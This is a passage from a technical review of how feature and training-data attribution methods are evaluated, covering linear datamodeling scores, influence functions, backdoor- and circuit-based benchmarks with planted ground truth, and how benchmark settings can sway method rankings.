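The evaluator also has to decide whether the truth concerns one training run or the average over runs. LDS uses the average, but someone auditing a deployed model may want to know why that particular model gave an answer, including any effects of its random seed. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, point out that LDS can't evaluate attributions for one specific checkpoint. They also found that scores computed on untrained networks were still informative, although such scores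 can reflect only the data and the architecture, not anything learned in a particular run.

The average outcome may also be an incomplete ground truth, because an example could make training outcomes more variable without changing their mean. LDS would miss this effect. *f-INE* (2025) therefore defines an example's influence by how easily one can distinguish the distribution of outcomes with the example from the distribution without it.

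### How noise lowers the score

Most evaluators train only a few models per subset, so the outputs they treat as the truth still contain noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) works out how much this noise lowers the score.

Write the output of one retrained model as F + ε, where F is the average output for that subset and ε is the noise from the seed. Averaging R seeds leaves the variance of F as it was and divides the variance of ε by R. The noise is unrelated to the attributions, so it adds nothing to the covariance between predictions and outputs. It only increases the variance in the denominator of the correlation. Therefore

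ρ_observed = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation with the noise-free averages, and λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of F across subsets.

The median λ over queries was 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a BERT model on QNLI (a set of question-and-answer pairs), and 0.39 for GPT-2 on the text collection WikiText-2. The image classifier's λ was probably higher because it started from random weights, whereas both language models started from a fixed pretrained model. With five seeds on CIFAR-10, a true correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.50/√(1 + 3.43/5), or about 0.385. The table applies the formula to other numbers of seeds.

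| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.458 | 0.424 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.491 | 0.482 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.495 |
| No noise | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With five seeds, noise would limit even a perfect method to a correlation of 0.77 on CIFAR-10. For a single query, the noise lowers every method's correlation by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Comparisons between data sets are less reliable. With five seeds, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 would score 0.385 and appear worse than a method with a true correlation of 0.42 on QNLI, which would score 0.41.

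Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal attenuation, because attenuation lowers the score by a similar amount each time. *dattri* (2024) computed LDS with five independent sets of subsets and found small error bars except for very poor methods, but error bars only show how much a score varies.

### Correcting for the noise

Adding more subsets doesn't remove the attenuation, and adding more seeds removes it slowly. Vary and colleagues estimate the variance of the noise, ε, and subtract it. They estimate it from the variance between models trained on the same subset, which requires only two seeds per subset. Suppose F has a variance of 1 and ε has a variance of 3.43. The average of two seeds then has a variance across subsets of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715. Subtracting half the estimated noise variance recovers F's variance of 1, which is the value to use in the correlation formula.

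Vary and colleagues also reproduced the conventional five-seed score with two seeds. This took between a fifth and a half of the training runs for the same accuracy.

A Spearman correlation computed from a small number of subsets has its own downward bias. Its expected value differs from the true correlation ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where M is the number of subsets and τ is the Kendall correlation, which is usually closer to zero than ρ. For normally distributed data with ρ = 0.50, τ is about 0.35, so the expected score is 0.41 with 4 subsets and 0.486 with 32. Averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the random errors but not the bias. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the bias corrected gave the same accuracy as 96 without the correction. Four subsets came within 3.2 percent of the score from 300, but each subset's output was an average over 40 models, so four subsets required 160 training runs.

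These savings are convincing for the five-seed score, because the reference was an ordinary average over other seeds. The noise-free score cannot be measured directly, so the researchers computed its reference by applying the same correction to other seeds. A flaw in the correction could therefore affect both the estimate and the reference. On CIFAR-10, the reference used 20 seeds, where the correction raises a typical correlation by only about 8 percent, so any shared flaw should be small. The conversion from Pearson to Spearman assumes normally distributed data. QNLI and WikiText-2 did not meet this assumption, but the average discrepancy across 220 settings was below 0.006.

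The attributions are noisy too, since they usually come from a trained model that depends on its own seed. Averaging the scores from several models raises the LDS, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict the LDS of a large ensemble from two members. Unlike noise in the reference, this noise makes the scores themselves worse, so an evaluator should correct for it only when users of the attributions will also average over several models.

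### When the effects don't add up

Even without noise, LDS would rest on the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its members' scores. Park and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that nearly all attribution methods rely on it. It is an axiom of Shapley values, and influence functions imply it because they are first-order approximations.

The assumption that the effects of examples add up fails when examples are useful only together. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if its training data contain k separate facts, and each fact is independently included in a random subset with probability ½. Adding up individual scores, however they are computed, can then explain at most k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance in the outcome, which is 67 percent for two facts, 43 percent for three and 27 percent for four.

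In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) tested a training data model that doesn't have this limit. Each term in the model is a product of factors, one for each group of training examples, and each factor depends on whether its group is present. A single term can represent the condition that all k facts are present. A sum of a few terms, or a related structure called a tensor train, can therefore describe dependences on many groups with few parameters.

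In their main experiment, a small transformer learned to combine three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3 to get from 2 to 16. The training data consisted of 24 groups, some of which taught the same relation and could replace each other. The researchers retrained the transformer on random subsets of the groups, fitted several models to the results, and used these models to predict the outcomes for unseen subsets. The table gives the normalised squared error of these predictions.

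| Model of the training data | Fitted to 512 subsets | Fitted to 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Additive plus pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the additive model, so its errors came from the assumption and not from a shortage of data.

Heidari and colleagues built this task to contain strong interactions, and the gains are smaller on ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the sum of products explained 66.8 percent of the variance on unseen subsets and the additive model explained 57.9 percent, though both figures varied by several points between splits of the data. On news classification, neither type of model was consistently better. On CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* (2022) had already found that additive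 predictions almost perfectly matched outputs averaged over 100 models per subset.

An evaluator can check the additivity assumption by fitting an additive model to the outputs of some of the retrained models and testing it on the others. Summing the scores in LDS does little harm if the additive model predicts those outputs well, but if it predicts them badly, a low LDS may be due more to the summing than to the scores. The evaluator can also use the retrained models to test a method that predicts interactions, by replacing the sum with the method's own prediction for each subset.

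### Methods fitted to the reference

The additive model in that check is a *linear datamodel*, and its coefficients can serve as attributions. To fit one, an experimenter trains models on many random subsets and chooses scores β that minimise

(1/M) Σ (predicted output − actual output)² + c Σ |βᵢ|

where the predicted output is the sum of β over the examples in the subset, and the second term pushes unneeded scores to zero. Park and colleagues call this method an oracle of sorts, because it does very well on LDS but can require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models.

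Fitting a datamodel is a search for scores that will do well on LDS, much as Zhou and Shah's method searches for scores that do well on deletion metrics. Testing the datamodel on the same subsets used to fit it would be meaningless. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a datamodel fitted to 300 subsets has far more scores than outputs to match. With a small enough penalty c, it could reproduce all 300 outputs exactly, including their noise. The test subsets therefore have to be held out, as they were in *Datamodels*.

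Testing on held-out subsets rules out memorisation, but these subsets are usually the same size as those used for fitting. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the data gives each of the two copied reviews a score of ½, and a test on other random halves will confirm that score. Neither the fit nor the test provides evidence about the effect of deleting one copy from the full data. Testing the same datamodel on subsets containing 90 percent of the data would show how well its scores apply to larger subsets.

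Methods based on gradients can also have this property, though it is harder to see. TRAK approximates a network as a linear model of its gradients and applies a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. Vary and colleagues computed TRAK scores from networks trained on random halves of the data, as the reference networks were, but computed influence functions from networks trained on all the data. This difference doesn't affect their conclusions about noise, but it could affect a comparison of the two methods' scores.

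### Influence functions and a target made to fit

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Removing example z from N examples shifts the minimum of the training loss, and a first-order approximation gives the new weights:

θ_new ≈ θ + (1/N)(G + μI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here θ is the trained weights, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example z, and G approximates the Hessian of the training loss. The *damping* μ makes the matrix invertible and keeps the weights from moving far.

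The original derivation of influence functions requires a training loss with a unique minimum and a model that has reached it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that neural networks usually meet neither condition. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, and called the estimates fragile.

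Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the approximation starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- The network may not have finished training.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The program inverts the matrix only approximately.

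The first three parts dominated in every task they tried, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different reference, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), which differs from the influence estimate only through the last two. It is the set of weights θ′ that minimises

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ′, θ) − (1/N) L(z; θ′) + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

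The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training examples. For squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared change in prediction i. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights near their old values. The PBRF thus describes a model that fits the removed example less well but otherwise changes as little as possible.

A model with a single weight shows how this can differ from retraining. It predicts the same number θ for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. Of its 100 training targets, 99 are 1 and one is 5, so the best prediction is 1.04. Training starts at 0 and stops halfway, at 0.52. Without the example whose target is 5, the same amount of training would reach 0.50.

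| How to compute the effect of the odd example | No damping | Damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0448 | 0.0224 |
| PBRF | 0.0453 | 0.0225 |
| Retraining for the same number of steps | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

The influence function matches the PBRF to within about 1 percent in both columns. Without damping, both overestimate the effect of retraining by more than a factor of two. Both use the same μ, so their agreement can't show which value of μ is right.

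The PBRF is a useful target for some purposes. It gives researchers a definite number to aim for when they improve the approximation, for instance with a faster way of inverting the matrix. The test is informative because an attempted improvement can fail it. The PBRF also doesn't require retraining from scratch, which matters for large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it as the target partly for that reason. Bae and colleagues show that it can still find influential or mislabelled examples.

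They go further and call it an alternative gold standard, partly because retraining can include the unwanted effect of training for longer. That argument applies when the retrained model gets more training than the original. When both get the same amount, as in the table, this effect is absent but the discrepancy remains.

The main objection to using the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as ground truth is that researchers chose it because influence functions approximate it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than as an approximation to retraining. Close agreement for small changes therefore follows from the derivation. To find out whether a model would still reproduce a passage if a certain book had been left out of its training data, someone would have to retrain the model without that book.

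Influence functions can be tested on that question with LDS. Park and colleagues found that the versions available in 2023 did much worse than TRAK on neural networks. Vary and colleagues used EK-FAC, a later version that approximates the matrix better. With scores averaged over ten models, it reached an LDS of 0.464 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. This moderate score is stronger evidence about training data than a near-perfect match with the PBRF, because the derivation of influence functions does not guarantee it.

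### Finding the right label and finding what matters

Another possible reference is a record of where each training example came from. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, compared such records with the effects of retraining. They trained a small model on 5,000 artificial tasks to predict labels in tables of data. A generator made each task and recorded its properties, such as whether it had missing values or a *shortcut*, a spurious feature that gives away the label.

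The researchers ranked the tasks with several attribution methods, removed some, retrained for the same number of steps, and measured the AUROC on 22 real data sets. Removing the top 5 percent according to influence functions lowered the average AUROC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four samples, and removing the bottom 5 percent raised it by 0.003. Removing the top 10 percent lowered it by only 0.012, so removing the next 250 tasks seems to have done no further harm. Noise or redundancy between tasks could explain this.

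For performance on data with shortcuts, the researchers measured how much more common shortcut tasks were in each ranking's top 5 percent than in the whole collection. They also measured how much more harm it did to remove the top-ranked shortcut tasks than to remove random shortcut tasks. TracIn, one of the methods, compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training.

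| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5 percent, relative to the collection | Extra harm from removing top-ranked shortcut tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 times | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 times | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 times | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

TracIn was better at finding tasks with the right label, but influence functions were better at finding tasks whose removal mattered, so the ranking of the two methods depended on whether labels or retraining served as ground truth. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the gap of 0.007 between the methods has no error estimate and random removals alone varied by 0.004 in the main experiment.

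The comparison among shortcut tasks is stronger evidence that labels and effects differ. Removing the shortcut tasks ranked highest by influence functions lowered the AUROC by 0.043, while removing an equal number at random lowered it by 0.016. (The difference is 0.027, slightly less than the 0.030 that the paper reports elsewhere.) Every removed task had a shortcut, so the label can't explain why removing one set lowered the AUROC more than twice as much as removing the other.

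## Can a planted mechanism supply an independent truth?

A *planted mechanism* is a dependence that a researcher builds into a model or its training data in order to know which units are responsible before running any attribution method. For example, a researcher who sets a network's weights so that it counts red pixels knows that red pixels matter without using integrated gradients or a deletion test. Because this ground truth comes from the construction, it can't contain the errors of another attribution method.

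Bouadi and colleagues plant a mechanism of this kind in training data with their shortcut records. They treat the records as lineage rather than causal truth, which is reasonable because the records show what went into the training but not what the model learned from it.

### Data that force a model to use a cue

The simplest construction is an artificial data set with one informative object per image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Because its models reach about 99 percent accuracy, the paper infers that they classify by the shape, and takes the shape's area as the true attribution map. If the backgrounds are unrelated to the classes, such accuracy does show that the models get their information from the shapes, but they may not use the whole shape, since one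 corner is enough to tell a square from a circle.

*AttributionLab* demonstrates the problem with a network trained on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right on both when the researchers showed it only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it was right on one of the two, which is chance. They conclude that it ignored the centre completely. The accuracy figures don't prove this, because the central object could have shifted the network's confidence without deciding the class. But they do show that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model relies on everything the designer planted.

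Photographs contain cues besides the planted one. The network in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* could tell birds from dogs by the background alone, but *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* reports that a model trained on the same data also did well when shown only the animals. An attribution that marks the animal may therefore be correct.

To prevent this, the same paper weakens the original cues before adding a new one. In a two-class task, the researchers keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). Next, they alter part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the positive images. Any model whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must be using these alterations. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the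 chance of reaching 95 percent accuracy without using them is below 1 in 10⁴³.

The correct region has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. An attribution that marks that edge is then correct.

The researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, each with one of five alterations, such as blurring or a watermark. Seventy exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For these, nearly all attribution should fall inside the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent of its attribution inside regions that covered 40 percent of the image, where random scores would put 40 percent.

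They also tested attention weights on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was more than 97 percent accurate, yet only 8.6 percent of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the words. The vectors at neighbouring positions may have carried the information about the articles, as Jain and Wallace suspected of similar networks.

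High accuracy shows that a model uses the cue, but the model may use other content too. Suppose the watermark moves a logit between −10 and 10, while the rest of the image adds between −4.5 and 4.5. The model is right every time because the rest never outweighs the watermark. But the watermark accounts for only 20 of the 29 points of possible movement, or 69 percent, so SHAP's average would be about right for such a model. The trained networks probably weren't this sensitive to the rest of the image, since it was useless for predicting the labels. To test this, someone would have to intervene by swapping the bird while holding the watermark fixed, then measure how far the logit moves. The result would depend on which birds they swapped in.

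### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a response that someone trains into a model so that a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, always produces a chosen answer. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use backdoors to test attribution methods. Their benchmark, BackX, starts from four criteria for a good test:

- The model stays the same throughout, which rules out retraining.
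- The altered inputs resemble the training data.
- There is a known correct attribution to compare with.
- The score changes whenever the attribution gets better or worse.

The BackX paper rates nine benchmarks or groups of benchmarks on these criteria, with up to one point per criterion. BackX gets 3.5 points and the others get 2 to 3. The criteria are sensible, but the ranking is weak evidence because the people who wrote the criteria and awarded the points also built BackX.

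For the main tests, they added a visible watermark to a tenth of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The resulting CIFAR-10 network assigned 100 percent of watermarked test images to the target class. Its accuracy on clean images was 92.8 percent, compared with 94.3 percent for a network without a backdoor. The ImageNet network assigned 99.8 percent of watermarked images to the target class, and its accuracy on clean images was 71.7 percent, compared with 72.4 percent without a backdoor. Apart from the backdoor, these networks perform much like ordinary ones.

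The evaluator then uses an attribution method to explain why an image with the trigger got the target label, and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean copy. If the method found the trigger, the target label should disappear and the original label return. Yang and colleagues measure both changes, because an attribution based on adversarial attacks might remove the target label without restoring the original one. They also report *trigger recall*, the share of the trigger's pixels that the method selects.

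The replacement values are unusually well justified here because the clean copy is the same image without the trigger, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what an absent trigger looks like. But the evaluator has still chosen a counterfactual, and the test still measures the effect of a swap. If a method finds only half the trigger, the swap creates an image with half a trigger, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Yang and colleagues argue that such images stay close to the originals, but concede that some of the problem remains.

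Trigger recall involves no swap, but it assumes that the model uses the whole trigger. A network may respond to only one corner of a watermark, as the network in *AttributionLab* responded only to the edge objects. A method that correctly marked just that corner would have low recall, even though swapping the corner for clean pixels would remove the target label. Low recall together with a successful swap therefore suggests that the assumed ground truth is wrong.

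In the comparison of nine methods, those based on gradients or integrated gradients generally found the visible trigger better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad did. Plain and smoothed gradients did best on CIFAR-10, while variants of integrated gradients did best on a set of traffic signs. The comparison leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which Yang and colleagues consider unreliable and too slow. They also chose settings for each family of methods, such as whether to ignore the signs of attribution values, after seeing which worked best on BackX, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

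A more visible trigger wasn't easier for the methods to find. Similarly, in the bird experiments, only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently with visibility.

### Weights set by hand

If someone writes the network's weights directly, there is no training process that could learn the wrong thing. *AttributionLab* builds a network that names the most common foreground colour in an image. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its basic part recognises a single whole number. Let ReLU be the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For a whole number x,

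A_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Therefore

D_N(x) = ReLU(A_{N−1}(x) − A_N(x))

is 1 only if x equals N. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers for red, green and blue. To recognise the colour (255, 127, 0), the network computes

ReLU(D₂₅₅(red) + D₁₂₇(green) + D₀(blue) − 2)

which is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, and pixels of rival colours lower it, so the correct attributions have known signs.

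DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels in this network but often got their signs wrong. Integrated gradients passed the paper's test, an F1 score of at least 0.5, when its baseline was the background's dark grey (20, 20, 20), but failed when the baseline was black.

That failure shows how the ground truth can still depend on a replacement rule even when every weight is known. One version of the network reacts erratically to any colour outside its list, including black, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. Turning the grey background black changes this network's output, so it is reasonable for integrated gradients with a black baseline to give the background some credit. The planted truth gives it none, because it treats the grey background as "nothing there".

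The researchers also used the planted truth to check the tests that other evaluators rely on. They ranked the attribution methods by agreement with the designed attributions and by three perturbation tests, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. *Sensitivity-N* removes random groups of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of the pixels' attribution scores.

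| Perturbation test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, the insertion ranking is unrelated to the designed one. The size of this drop in agreement depends on how erratic the researchers made the network, so it isn't a measure of how much unfamiliar inputs distort tests on trained networks. Even when the network doesn't react to unfamiliar colours, the insertion and deletion rankings differ considerably from the designed one.

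### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates the construction for transformers. Its compiler turns a short program in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute, into the weights of a working model.

One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer first marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. The format requires attention and MLP layers to alternate, so the compiler adds an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing. An evaluator therefore knows which parts should get credit and which should get none.

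The compiler also gives each variable its own directions in the model's internal space, whereas trained models are thought to pack many features into overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. Lindner and colleagues create some superposition by training a projection that compresses a compiled model into fewer dimensions. The compressed models drop unnecessary features and store less important ones in overlapping directions. But most weights in a compiled model are zero, and the parts that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterward.

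### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, combine a known circuit with ordinary training. They start from a compiled model and train a new transformer, with up to four attention heads per layer, to compute the same thing in the same way. Each part of the program gets a counterpart in the new model, and the training penalises three kinds of error:

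- The new model gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- After the same part is swapped in both models for its activation on another input, the two models give different answers.
- Swapping a part of the new model that has no counterpart in the program changes the answer.

InterpBench adds the third penalty to an earlier method, which did not constrain the other parts of the network, so those parts could take over some of the computation. In tests on 16 tasks, some parts outside the planned circuit had large effects under the earlier method and much smaller ones with the penalty. Training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. InterpBench now has 86 such models, one that performs a simplified version of the name task and 85 that come from compiled programs.

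InterpBench's ground truth isn't independent of interventions, because training enforces it by swapping activations. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2, where one part of the model supplies 3x and another always supplies 2. Swapping the second part's activation for its value on a different input changes nothing, so InterpBench can count that part as outside the circuit. Setting that activation to zero, however, lowers the output by 2. An attribution method designed to measure the effect of zeroing would correctly report this change, but the benchmark would mark it as an error. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that parts outside the circuit can make such constant contributions.

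This may favour methods that also rely on swaps, but using swaps doesn't guarantee that a method does well. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, was clearly better than a method that trains a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). Attribution patching did poorly even though it estimates the same kind of effect, while its version with integrated gradients did nearly as well as ACDC.

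### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds (Hesse et al., 2023) plants less of the mechanism than the other constructions do, because the network can learn to recognise a class from only some of its defining parts. A program draws the images, so the evaluator can remove a wing and show exactly what was behind it. This makes the removal unusually clean, but the reference is still leave-one-out, so it can miss the importance of parts that can replace one another.

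Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this design to other kinds of data. They reduce the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 of the 50 classes distinguishable. For time series, they trace each silhouette's outline and record its distance from a fixed centre at up to 1,251 points. Removing a wing from the drawing then changes the corresponding part of the series.

Their data for tables have three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

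0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The intervention lowers one feature by a single step, which keeps the altered input within the range of the training data. The results below include the five methods tested on both images and tables. *Overlap* compares the scores with the reference, both expressed as shares of a total, and 1 is a perfect match. The AUC is a version of AUROC that compares relevant pixels with randomly chosen ones.

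| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Tables, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |

On silhouettes, LIME ranks last on overlap and first on AUC. The researchers explain that LIME and KernelSHAP start by dividing the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background but doesn't help them credit the right part of the bird. The differences in overlap are small, and the scores vary widely between images.

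The gradient's near-perfect result on tables probably comes from the choice of intervention. The reference is the effect of changing a feature by only 0.01, which a gradient estimates well. In the formula, with input (1, 0.2, 0.2), lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.00006, compared with 0.0037 for x₂ and 0.0019 for x₃, so x₁ ranks last. Setting each feature to 0 instead reduces the sum by 0.5, 0.077 and 0.039, so x₁ ranks first. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used a baseline of 0, so they estimated the effects of this second intervention. The design supplies only clean inputs and the reference values are measured effects, although the paper presents them as importance known by design.

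### Known units, unknown credit

Even a fully known mechanism may not determine the size of each score. The compiled program that computes the share of "x" tokens needs both its MLP layer and its attention head. At the last token of the input "x a c x", removing one part at a time gives each a score of 0.5, while Shapley values give each 0.25. We know from the program that both parts contribute to the computation, but not which score is right.

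The bird experiments run into the same difficulty when the original labels keep some of their predictive value. With r = 0.8, a model could reach 80 percent accuracy from the bird and 100 percent from the watermark. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* calculates that the watermark's Shapley share of a perfect model's accuracy must then be at least 1.5 − r, or 70 percent. The share can be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent, depending on how well that particular model can classify the bird without the watermark, and only an intervention on the model can narrow this range.

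*AttributionLab* avoids this by designing its task so that adding or removing any relevant pixel has the same effect. For most other planted mechanisms, retrieval metrics such as precision and AUROC are the safest choice, because the only ground truth they require is which units belong to the mechanism.

### Do the rankings carry over to ordinary models?

A limited search found no study that ranks the same attribution methods on planted and ordinary models and compares the rankings. The two rankings may well differ. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings diverged widely even among ordinary models when the architecture, data set or test changed, and stayed consistent only between checkpoints from the same training run.

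Gupta and colleagues made a related comparison using only one method, ACDC. On 11 tasks, they used it to choose which parts to ablate at various thresholds, and recorded the remaining accuracy. The results for ordinary trained models correlated better with those for InterpBench models than with those for compiled ones. This supports training planted models rather than compiling them, but a test of one method can't show whether several methods would keep the same ranking.

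The MIB results allow a rough comparison of how two pairs of methods rank on planted and ordinary models, though the scores for the two kinds of model measure different things. Adding integrated gradients to attribution patching helped on InterpBench and, on average, on MIB's language models. Using counterfactual replacement values instead of averages helped on the language models but did slightly worse on MIB's one model with a known circuit, which comes from InterpBench.

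Some differences between planted and ordinary networks directly affect how attribution methods work. In the colour network of *AttributionLab*, the function D_N rises with slope 1 to a peak of 1 at x = N, then falls with slope −1. Every pixel of a listed colour sits exactly on that peak, where the gradient depends on a software convention. Inputs to trained networks rarely fall on such a point, so the gradient method's score on this network may be a poor guide to its accuracy on others.

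InterpBench has the opposite problem, because its training removes self-repair, a difficulty that ordinary models have. A backup that restored the old answer after a swap would incur the second penalty, so training eliminates it. Overlooking backups therefore doesn't lower a method's score on this benchmark, but the same method could do badly on GPT-2.

*AttributionLab* accordingly uses one failure to refute the claim that a method works on every network of a certain kind, but doesn't treat a success as confirming it. A success is more relevant when the cue is planted in a copy of the model one wants to explain, with the same architecture and most of the same data. BackX comes close to this, since its networks classify clean images almost as well as ordinary networks do. But a backdoor overrides everything else in the image, and a method that finds such a dominant cue may still miss the many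 weaker cues behind an ordinary prediction.

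## How can a benchmark avoid favouring the methods that resemble it?

Most benchmarks compare attributions with measured effects instead of planted mechanisms, so the result depends on the evaluator's choices. The evaluator can make those choices before seeing any results and report enough detail to show whether a method scored highest because it estimates effects well or because it resembles the test.

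### How much the settings matter

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how far someone could steer a benchmark using only settings common in the literature. They scored image attributions by the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better. They varied the number of pixels removed at each step (three options), what replaced those pixels (two kinds of noise, or blurring) and whether the attributions were normalised, giving 18 combinations. They compared the gradient, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

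On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with noise put the gradient first (20.23) and LRP last (25.19). Blurring them put LRP first (19.31), ahead of the gradient (22.96). The researchers then searched for the combination that most helped each method against the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they found a winning combination for every method:

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
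|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the area appears to be a sum over steps, and removing fewer pixels at a time gives more steps and a larger total. KernelSHAP wins by only 0.40, on 500 images and with no error estimate. On each of the other three data sets, there was at least one method that the search could not make win, and on ImageNet the gradient won with every combination shown. The experiment shows that an evaluator could exploit this freedom, but it doesn't show that anyone has.

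### Should the results be averaged?

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks, so that no single setting decides the result. They call this average the *Mean Resilience Rank*. The evaluator still chooses which settings to allow, though, and each extra setting multiplies the computation.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose method A beats method B under two of three rules. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A has the better average (1.33 against 1.67). Now add two weak methods that lose to both A and B, except that they beat A under the third rule. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither method's scores have changed.

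The published ranks are also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. LRP's average rank on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, corresponds to second place with a standard deviation of zero, but LRP came last on that dataset under some of the combinations shown.

A more basic objection is that averaging combines scores that answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that a score *should* change with the baseline, because each baseline defines a different question. They count this as a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline, or present a score that depends on it as the canonical one. Suppose one method has a correlation of 0.9 with the effects of zeroing and 0.1 with the effects of counterfactual replacement, and another has 0.5 with both. Both average 0.5, but an engineer who plans to zero components should use the first.

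This objection is right about settings that define the question, such as the replacement rule. It is weaker for settings that no user cares about, such as the random seed or how many pixels the program removes per step. An evaluator can average results over the settings no user cares about and report results separately for each choice of the settings that define the question.

The steps below use one example. A team wants to disable attention heads that a language model doesn't need for the name task, and has to choose an attribution method to find them. The model has 500 heads, and the team has 200 prompts.

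### Step 1: State the claim and the target quantity

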